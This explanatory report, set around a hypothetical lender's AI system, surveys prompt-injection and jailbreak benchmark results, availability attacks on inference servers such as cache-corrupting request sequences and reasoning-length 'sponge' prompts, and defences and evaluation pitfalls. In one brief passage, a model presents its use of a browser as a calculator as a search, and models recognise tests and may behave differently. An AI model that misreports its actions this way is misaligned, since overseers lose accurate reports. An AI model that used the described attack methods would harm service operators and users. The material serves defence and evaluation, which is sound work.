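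Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table can't rank them. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure the least computing power needed to break each defence. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors isn't robust. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but Evtimov and colleagues' work factor suggests that such a defence could still be useful if a day of computing costs more than the attacker would gain.

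Whether an attack is profitable depends partly on whether attackers can share the result. Suppose it costs 10,000 to find hidden text that gets a loan application past the lender's document reader. No single applicant would pay that for an approval worth 200. But if the same text works for everyone, 100 applicants could pay 100 each and still profit.

### Fifteen rounds against newer models

Newer models resist a single attack much better, but persistent attackers still sometimes succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded when the attacker could read the replies and change its approach over 15 rounds.

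The model under attack had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't detect that someone was probing it. A lender's assistant is in a similar position when an applicant opens a new chat after every refusal. A service that tracks its users could detect this kind of probing better than the model alone.

A model that resisted most attacks could also be weak in a particular scenario. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. The reported margins of error match nine successes in 15 runs against one in 15, so these percentages are rough, but the difference is large. The models' rankings agreed only weakly from one scenario to another. The lender would learn more by testing models on the tasks its assistant performs than by comparing their averages.

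Together, three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone. Most of the attacks they wrote were unlike those in existing benchmarks, which supports Nasr and colleagues' complaint about fixed sets of attacks.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

OpenAI now trains its models against an attacker it built, a language model introduced in *GPT-Red* (2026). The attacker learned to find weaknesses through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached near-perfect scores on commonly used tests. This approach addresses one of Nasr and colleagues' criticisms, that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. They argue that in image recognition, only training that keeps generating stronger attacks has given meaningful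 protection.

In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The pattern continued in the next generation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. Its resistance to indirect attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Cross reports the October results for the company's two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Expressed as attack success rates, the figures are:

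| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

By these figures, an indirect attack is almost 14 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra, although the two models resist direct attacks equally well. If the lender used Sol to read applicants' letters, testing it with instructions typed into a chat window would make it look much safer than it is.

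OpenAI made these measurements itself, and GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the tests, so the results could overstate the models' robustness. Gray Swan, an outside company that develops tools for attacking AI models, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections selected from its public contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are higher than OpenAI's partly because they count repeated attempts. However, the attacks dated from early 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

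Results also vary widely between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. In separate tests, Gray Swan measured how often a single jailbreak attempt got help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

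All of these rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against most defences in 2025. This is partly because models have improved, but also because 15 attempts, or a reused collection of attacks, test a model much less severely than an attacker with a large computing budget who studies one particular defence. OpenAI's table gives roughly the odds for an applicant who can submit only one letter, but not for a criminal group that can test thousands of letters on the same model before submitting one.

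### Few recorded incidents

Security specialists worry about prompt injection more than the public record of attacks would suggest. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports on the August 2026 ranking of language-model risks by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time in a row, but it would have fallen outside the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

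According to OWASP, fewer clear cases of injection reach a public database because companies work hard to prevent it. That may be true, but the record would look the same if the danger were smaller than practitioners think. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. A job applicant or researcher whose hidden text worked has no reason to report it, and the deceived company sees only a favourable assessment. By contrast, Coker notes that practitioners' concern about leaks of sensitive information closely matches the recorded incidents.

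The laboratory results justify caution regardless of the incident count, because attackers with enough attempts still succeed against strong models. Their gain depends on what the model can do. An applicant who takes control of the lender's assistant gains little if it can only explain loans, but can use it to get a loan if it can also change the income on an application. OWASP advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go.

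## Requests that crash, stall or exhaust the service

An availability attack disrupts the service itself, whereas a person who tricks the lender's assistant needs it to keep running. Ordinary use can also disrupt the service.

Requests can crash, stall or exhaust a service in four ways. A malformed request can violate an assumption that the server's programmers made but never checked. Valid requests that would each succeed alone can cause a fault when they arrive together. A single valid request can make the model do far more work than usual. Finally, enough ordinary requests will overload any server.

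All four can happen by accident. The website team might send a field in the wrong form, a busy afternoon might produce an unlucky combination of requests, an applicant might ask a question that takes the model minutes to answer, and an advert for a low interest rate might bring ten times the usual traffic. An attacker can cause the same problems deliberately by searching for the worst case and repeating it.

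### Malformed requests that the server doesn't check

An inference engine is a program that loads a language model and uses it to answer requests. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 929 bugs in the engines vLLM, Llama.cpp, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They sampled bug reports closed by December 2024 and spent more than 500 hours sorting them by symptom and cause.

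| Symptom | During setup or model conversion | While starting or running the service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 240 | 363 | 603 |
| Unexpected output | 1 | 121 | 122 |
| Feature doesn't work | 14 | 93 | 107 |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Hidden error | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The total is 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. Crashes are by far the most common symptom, but 40% of them happened before the engine could receive a request, and some of the other 363 happened during startup. Only 10 bugs came from failing to parse or check a request properly. Another 37 came from handling errors badly, which can turn one bad input into a crash.

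Llama.cpp hung without a warning when a request contained one badly formed setting, because it hadn't validated the setting. It also crashed on an input outside the permitted range instead of returning an error. MLC-LLM crashed at the start of a conversation because its code didn't handle an empty list of tokens. vLLM crashed even on valid requests for output in a fixed format, a feature it was supposed to support.

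A crash does more harm than an error message because many users share the same process. If the lender's assistant rejects a malformed message, only one applicant has to try again, whereas an engine crash interrupts everyone's conversation until the engine restarts. If the website then automatically resends the unanswered request, the engine may crash again.

The remedy is to check each request before it reaches the engine and to make sure an error in one request ends only that request. Liu and colleagues counted bug reports, so their figures don't show how often engines crash in normal use. Developers have also changed all five engines since 2024.

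### Valid requests that fail only in combination

Some faults depend on several requests, so checking requests one at a time can't catch them. Liu and colleagues attribute 39 bugs to mistakes in handling simultaneous work. In Llama.cpp, for example, several workers shared a variable when each should have had its own copy. In a related fault, TensorRT-LLM couldn't process requests that used a certain setting at the same time as requests that didn't.

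*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a program that searches for such faults. GRIEF alters a timed sequence of events in which clients send requests, wait, cancel or disconnect, whereas most fuzzing programs alter one input at a time. It can add or remove a cancellation, join parts of two sequences, or shift the timing so that two requests overlap. It monitors response times, memory use and other signals from the server, and keeps the sequences that strain the server so that it can alter them further.

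Such requests can strain the KV cache, where an engine stores intermediate results for processed tokens so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Engines also reuse cached results when two requests begin with the same text. If an engine loads the wrong request's results, the model continues from the wrong state.

A changed answer doesn't prove that this has happened, since a language model's output can vary for harmless reasons. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious sequence with random sampling turned off. If the replay gives a different answer, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and calculates:

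gap = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

Suppose the replay gives its own token a probability of 50% and the original token 48%. The gap in log probability is about 0.04, so a small rounding difference could have changed the choice, and GRIEF dismisses the case. If the original token instead has a probability of 0.1%, the gap is about 6.2, and a server fault is a much better explanation. Where GRIEF can also observe the cache directly, it reports only anomalies that recur in at least two-thirds of the reruns.

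Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers have confirmed. Their table lists only 13:

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the stored state of another | 7 | 7 |
| One request slows down others | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

The table accounts for all 10 confirmed faults, so the disagreement concerns only unconfirmed ones. Two of the faults have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

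### Wrong answers, stalled users and a delayed crash

One of the catalogued faults, CVE-2026-7141, can change the answer to another user's question. Zhao and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87 in all ten trials. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model answered 63 in all ten, because it left out the friend's 24. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

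In another problem, the model reached the right answer, 20, and then kept rechecking it until the reply was cut off. The marking program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer. In both cases someone else's request was responsible, and the user could not have known.

The attacker has little control over the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the harmful request with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. The fault therefore differs from prompt injection, in which the attacker's words matter. The unchanged answers are also hard to reconcile with their description of one symptom as a value copied from another request. Damage to the stored state seems a better explanation for the missing 24 outfits.

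A second fault let one client block almost all other clients' requests. Eight clients were using a vLLM server, and 3,618 of their requests received a first token after a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds. Then another client began sending the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. During the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After the interference stopped, the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

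Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, though their published medians give a ratio of about 1,550. Both ratios understate the damage because they exclude requests that never received a token.

Besides taking a long time to process, the harmful request added work to the loop that directs the whole engine, and the operating system kept pausing that loop while the graphics processor sat idle. vLLM can process part of a long prompt alongside other requests in each step, but that doesn't help when the code that does this isn't running.

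The third fault crashed SGLang while it was serving a model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The engine's record of which adapters were in use stopped matching the adapters it had loaded, and an internal check then shut the process down. Each request in the sequence was valid, and the server could handle each kind of load on its own.

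The server crashed some time after the requests that caused the crash, so the log recorded normal processing and successful replies until then. An engineer who looked only at the last request would probably blame the wrong one. GRIEF saves the full sequence of requests with their timings, and replaying it crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

These experiments used a few versions of two engines on the researchers' own machines, and the speed and crash tests used a very small model. They don't show how often customers of commercial services encounter these faults. But the small model left plenty of spare capacity on a fast processor, so the results can't be due to overload.

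### How one request can cause excessive work

A valid request can also exhaust a server that has no bugs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that increase the time or energy a model needs. Many of them rely on work amplification, in which a request of ordinary size causes a disproportionate amount of computation. Limits on message size or the number of requests can miss these attacks because the computation happens inside the model.

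Work amplification requires a stage where the amount of computation depends on the content of the input. The lender's scoring model offers little room for this because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every applicant. An object detector, which marks objects in a photograph, first proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates, so an image that produces more boxes takes more computation. Some networks stop early when their confidence is high, and an attacker can keep it low so that they run longer. A language model does another round of computation for every token, so the total depends on when it stops. For an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools, the total also depends on how many calls it makes.

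Gu and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio:

amplification factor = work caused by the attack ÷ median work for comparable normal requests

If a normal request produces a 500-token answer and an attack of similar size produces 20,000 tokens, the attack increases output by a factor of 40. This factor depends heavily on the normal request chosen for comparison, so an attack looks more powerful when compared with a request for a one-word answer than with a request for a difficult calculation.

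An attack can make a model do extra work without changing its answer. Gu and colleagues' OverThink attack hides irrelevant puzzles in public text that a reasoning model reads while answering a question. The model spends up to 46 times as many tokens reasoning but still answers correctly. If an applicant put such a puzzle in a letter, the loan officer could still receive a good summary. A monitor that checked only the quality of summaries would miss the attack, but one that recorded tokens or processing time could detect it.

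Research on this kind of attack grew after Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples in 2021. These inputs are designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Against language models, they often raised both by a factor of about 30, and they increased one online translator's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from processing and generating more tokens. Sponge examples also made more of a network's internal values non-zero, which reduces the benefit of hardware that skips zeros. The effect on image models was weaker. A later study could not reproduce the original results on image classifiers and measured an energy increase of at most about 3%.

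High default limits on output length made translation models easier to exploit. Gu and colleagues report that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models examined allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. An attack that kept a model generating text could reach that limit.

### ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap

Attackers can make reasoning models use much more computation than other models, because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. More successful attacks normally take longer to test, because the attacker has to wait for the full reply. To avoid this wait, they used a small network that predicts the length of the reasoning from the target's internal state after it has read the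 puzzle. A prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 191 seconds for a full reply.

The table compares the average number of tokens that ten models produced for short factual questions, competition mathematics problems and ReasoningBomb's puzzles. The puzzles are at most 256 tokens long and come from the version of the attack that drew the longest replies on average.

| Model | Factual questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb |
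|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron 3 | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

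The puzzles drew about 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions but only 1.6 times as many as the mathematics problems. For Kimi K2, the mathematics problems took longer than the puzzles. A student with difficult homework can therefore cost a provider nearly as much as an attacker, and the provider can't identify an attack from the length of the response alone. In one test, two filters that checked the puzzles' text for unnatural wording or an apparent attempt to cause long reasoning flagged only 0.2% of them.

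Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7 for a version with shorter puzzles. This ratio is the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt, so any brief question with a long answer has a high ratio. It doesn't mean that the attack used 287 times the resources of a normal request.

In a simulation of the effect on other users, the server handled one request at a time and allowed replies of up to about 32,000 tokens. When attacks made up 10% of requests, they took 64.3% of the computing time, and normal requests served per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, attacks took 27.4% of the time, and normal requests served per minute fell from 9.65 to 6.90. Real servers handle many requests at once, so a single long reply would block other users less than in this simulation.

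In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used even less information, searching for 20-token prompts that draw long replies by measuring only the length of each reply. They tested eight models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Lumimaid, Magistral, a model the paper calls GPT-o4, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's version of R1 and a small Qwen3 model from DeepSeek. For four of the eight, the search needed only 10,000 output tokens to find a prompt that drew more than 4,000 tokens. At listed prices, that cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others took up to 100,000 tokens, or 44 cents for GPT-o4.

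That definition of success is modest for a reasoning model, since competition mathematics problems took about three times as many tokens on average in Liu and colleagues' tests. The prompts also worked poorly on unrelated models, where most replies stayed below 800 tokens. An attacker would usually have to search again for each target, though the search takes little compute.

Li and colleagues then attacked their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four older consumer graphics cards. They sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server was still slow with a limit of 256. Only a limit of 128 tokens, which is too short for many useful answers, kept the server stable.

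The server's low capacity explains much of this result. Ten replies a minute, each at most 256 tokens long, total no more than 43 tokens a second. A server that can't keep up with that rate would also struggle with a few ordinary users.

### What a limit on tokens achieves

A simple calculation shows how much a token limit can help on a stronger server. Suppose the lender's assistant runs on a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, and a normal answer takes 500. Ignoring the cost of reading the prompts:

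requests per second = tokens per second ÷ tokens per answer = 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20

If each of an attacker's requests makes the model generate 20,000 tokens, one request every two seconds is enough to use all of the server's capacity. If the lender limits answers to 2,000 tokens, the attacker has to send five requests a second. The last column shows how many accounts the attacker needs if the lender allows each account ten requests a minute.

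| Type of request | Tokens each | Requests that fill the server | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 20 a second | 120 |
| Attack, no limit | 20,000 | 1 every 2 seconds | 3 |
| Attack, 2,000-token limit | 2,000 | 5 a second | 30 |

The limit makes the attack ten times as hard, but it also cuts off any legitimate answer longer than 2,000 tokens. The lender may accept this, since few loan questions need answers that long. A company that sells help with mathematics could not accept it, because nine of the ten models in Liu and colleagues' table needed more than 3,000 tokens on average for the competition problems, and five needed more than 12,000.

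An attack can be expensive even if the server never slows down. If the lender pays another company 10 dollars per million output tokens, a normal answer costs half a cent and a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents. A thousand attack requests then cost the lender, not the attacker, 200 dollars. Liu and colleagues point out that providers with flat-rate subscriptions have the same problem, because the customer pays the same fee however much the model writes.

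### Rate limits, timeouts and isolation

A rate limit restricts how many requests each account can send in a given period. It works well against high volume, whether the cause is an attacker or a colleague's program stuck in a loop. But under a limit on requests, a 50-token reply counts the same as a 20,000-token reply. The lender would do better to limit each account's tokens or computing time, so that a request that needs more computation uses up more of the allowance.

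Limits on individual accounts fail when one attacker controls many accounts. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which a small model on a user's device answers easy inputs and sends uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. An attacker can fill the cloud model's queue by making many inputs look uncertain. During a flood from many false identities, limiting the total number of inputs from unverified users cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. The service stayed fast partly by refusing more legitimate requests from unverified users, 52.1% instead of 2.8%.

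A timeout stops a request that has run for too long. It works whatever the cause, including a model that keeps generating text without stopping, but the user gets a partial answer or none. It also acts only after the server has spent the time, so in the 10,000-token example, a 30-second timeout would still let each attack request use its share of the server for up to 30 seconds.

A scheduler can instead interrupt a long answer without ending it. Li and colleagues tested a method that gives each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and then sends it to the back of the queue. This kept a server with eight specialised processors running during a ThinkTrap attack, while a detector of repeated phrases could handle only a few dozen attack prompts. However, people with long legitimate questions had their answers repeatedly interrupted, and several attackers working together could still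 fill the queue.

Isolation limits the damage by separating users. The lender could run its assistant on one server and its staff's document reader on another, so that an applicant who crashed the first would not affect the second. Requests on one server also couldn't corrupt the other's cache. Separate servers cost more because neither can use the other's spare capacity. Users of the same server can still interfere with each other.

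### Limiting work before an expensive stage

A work budget limits how much computation one request can cause at a given stage. It works only if it applies before the expensive step. Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits what enters a stage, from an emission cap, which limits only what leaves it.

For example, the lender might use an object detector to find the fields in photographs of payslips. Suppose the detector compares every pair of candidate boxes to remove duplicates:

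comparisons = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A normal photograph with 100 candidate boxes needs 4,950 comparisons, and a hostile one with 10,000 needs about 50 million. If the software keeps only the best 10 boxes after comparing them all, the output is shorter but the server does just as many comparisons. If it keeps the 300 most promising boxes before comparing them, it needs at most 44,850 comparisons, but it may discard a real field from a crowded document.

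Published results don't always distinguish between reducing a model's output and reducing its computation. In one evaluation that Gu and colleagues discuss, four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes when a detector could return up to 300 results, and between 6 and 8 when the maximum was 10. Because the software applied that limit after removing duplicates, the result doesn't show that the detector did any less work. The lower limit does protect the next program in line, which receives fewer boxes.

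A limit on output tokens limits the computation a language model uses to write a response, since each token takes one step. The limit must include hidden reasoning, or the model could generate 20,000 reasoning tokens before a 50-token answer. Reading a long prompt also takes computation, so prompt length needs its own cap. Asking the model to be brief can't replace a limit on output tokens, because the model may not follow the instruction.

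A budget protects only the stage where it applies. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for software that tracks objects across video frames, which caps the number of objects the software has to match. In one tracker, the cap cut the tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. In a second tracker, a step before the cap still took about 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds. Agents have the same problem when each tool call stays within its limit but the agent keeps making more calls. In one attack, altered tool descriptions led agents into chains of calls that used more than 60,000 tokens, so the operator would also need a budget for the whole task.

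### When a slower model becomes a failed system

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly matter to the user. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a service whose stages run one after another. If an attack makes one stage A times as slow, and that stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time, then:

total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Suppose the lender's website normally takes 2 seconds to process an application, including half a second to read the payslip, and gives up after 10 seconds. Here f is 0.25. If an attack makes the payslip reader 10 times as slow, the whole process takes 3.25 times as long, and the applicant gets a decision after 6.5 seconds. If the reader is 20 times as slow, the process would take 11.5 seconds, so the application fails. The most the reader can slow down before applications fail is a factor of 17, and this limit depends as much on the rest of the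 website as on the model.

In measured attacks, too, the whole system slows down less than the affected stage. In a camera system for self-driving cars, one attack slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole system by a factor of 28.4. The delay still made the car crash in about 95% of simulated drives, because a car has very little time to spare.

The formula leaves out queues, which can turn a small overload into a long delay. If incoming requests need 12,000 tokens a second and the server produces 10,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 tokens a second. After ten minutes it reaches 1.2 million tokens, and a new request waits two minutes even though the overload is only 20%. Delays continue after the attack ends, until the server clears the backlog.

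Limits can also change the kind of failure without preventing it. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a chain of models that already had batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds. Under attack, the operators could either let the chain slow from 0.578 to 0.006 completed inputs a second or keep it running by discarding 96.7% of the data. At the lender, the outcome would depend on what the website does when the model is late. An overload would delay applicants if the website saves their applications for later, but would cause a series of wrongful rejections if it treats a missing score as zero.

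## Why accuracy does not reveal these failures, and what to measure instead

A lender can report that its scoring model is 90% accurate while its overloaded service turns missing scores into rejections. Its data scientists measured that accuracy on old loans, and their test did not include an overloaded service, monthly incomes sent as annual ones, or letters with hidden instructions.

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 people who work with machine learning to pick their five main problems with models in live use. Silent failure came first, with 19 votes. Data unlike the training data got 17 and adversarial attacks got 9. When asked how they learn that a model is failing, 19 mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and online forums, so the counts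 are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Still, if a team learns about errors from its users, its tests are missing those errors.

### Rare requests barely move an average

Accuracy is an average over a test distribution, the mix of requests from which developers draw their test cases. Each kind of request counts in proportion to its share of the mix:

total error = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of requests × error rate for that kind)

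Suppose the lender could mark every live answer as right or wrong and found the following.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Error rate | Added to total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.5% | 4% | 3.90 points |
| Misformatted | 2% | 50% | 1.00 point |
| Hostile | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 points |
| All | 100% | 5.35% | 5.35 points |

Overall accuracy is 94.65%, only 1.35 points below accuracy on clean requests, even though nine out of ten attacks succeed.

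The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Cutting the error rate on hostile requests from 90% to 10% would lower total error by 0.40 percentage points, less than the 0.49 points from cutting the rate on clean requests from 4% to 3.5%. A team judged on accuracy would therefore work on clean requests, although the improvement on hostile requests would stop almost 90% of the successful attacks.

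### The mix changes after the test

If a trick for getting loans spreads on a forum, hostile requests might grow from 0.5% to 5% of the total. With misformatted requests still at 2%, clean ones fall to 93%, and total error becomes:

0.93 × 4% + 0.02 × 50% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.22%

Total error has risen by nearly three-quarters, even though the model and its error rate on each kind of request have not changed. Attackers largely control the share of hostile requests because they decide how many to send.

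### Some requests never reach the test

Developers usually clean their data before they test a model, often by deleting rows with missing or unreadable values. The lender's live service has to handle misformatted applications, but if the data scientists deleted that 2% from their test data, they would measure an error rate of 4.44% instead of 5.35%.

Requests that time out have no answer to mark. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests time out and the model answers 912 of the other 950 correctly. Its accuracy is 96% if the team counts only answered requests and 91.2% if it counts all 1,000. An overload can raise accuracy on answered requests if the requests that time out are ones the model would have got wrong.

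### How much a test without failures rules out

A team might test 10,000 requests and find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. That could still mean 300 failures in a million similar requests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

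A test result holds only for requests like those in the test. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions aren't 10,000 independent tests, and a test without hostile requests gives no upper bound on how often attacks succeed.

### Attackers can try again

An attacker who fails can usually send another request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

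If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Adaptive attackers can do better. In the tests that allowed 15 rounds, they succeeded up to 19% of the time, whereas independent attempts at 1% each would succeed 14% of the time.

A test that tries each attack only once can't distinguish a service that withstands repeated attempts from one that doesn't. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against each of two services. In the first, every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, so an attack repeated 100 times has a 63% chance of working at least once. In the second, 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do, so repeating a failed attack is useless and the chance stays at 1%.

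Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that real models are often closer to the first case. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small downloadable models. They collected one answer by always choosing the model's most probable next token, then 10,000 by random sampling.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
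|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama 3.1 8B after one try and much safer after 10,000. The figures in the last column may be too high, because another model judged the answers. Over 10,000 tries, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, though its error rate may vary between models.

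A service can report how often attackers succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of a single rate. Measuring this requires attackers, human or automated, who see the replies and adapt, and the result applies only to the number of attempts and level of skill tested.

### Test sets drawn from live traffic

Accuracy does capture failures that are common and stable. If 3% of applicants misspell "loan" every month, a random sample of last month's messages will contain about the same share of misspellings as next month's messages, and the measured accuracy will reflect them.

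OpenAI uses this idea to predict how often a new language model will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Across several releases, the predicted rates differed from the live rates by a median factor of 1.5. Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all traditional tests.

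*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives more detail on this work, which covered about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7.

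The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no advantage. Its largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and live software, not to changes in what users asked.

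They also left out API requests, which come from other teams' programs, and conversations with attached files, where attackers can hide instructions. The results therefore mostly concern ordinary chat. OpenAI adds that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Accuracy on the line

A second defence of accuracy is that models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar data against their accuracy on unfamiliar data, using a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. The points often lay close to a straight line. The table uses R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

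| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| Small photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Small photographs | The same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

Accuracy usually fell on the unfamiliar data, but the models mostly ranked in the same order. A lender choosing between two models could therefore use a test on last year's applicants to help judge which would be more accurate on this year's, even if it couldn't predict how accurate either would be.

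The pattern did not hold for images of tissue from a hospital that the models had not seen in training. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so images from a new hospital can break a model's assumptions, much as a change in another team's data format can.

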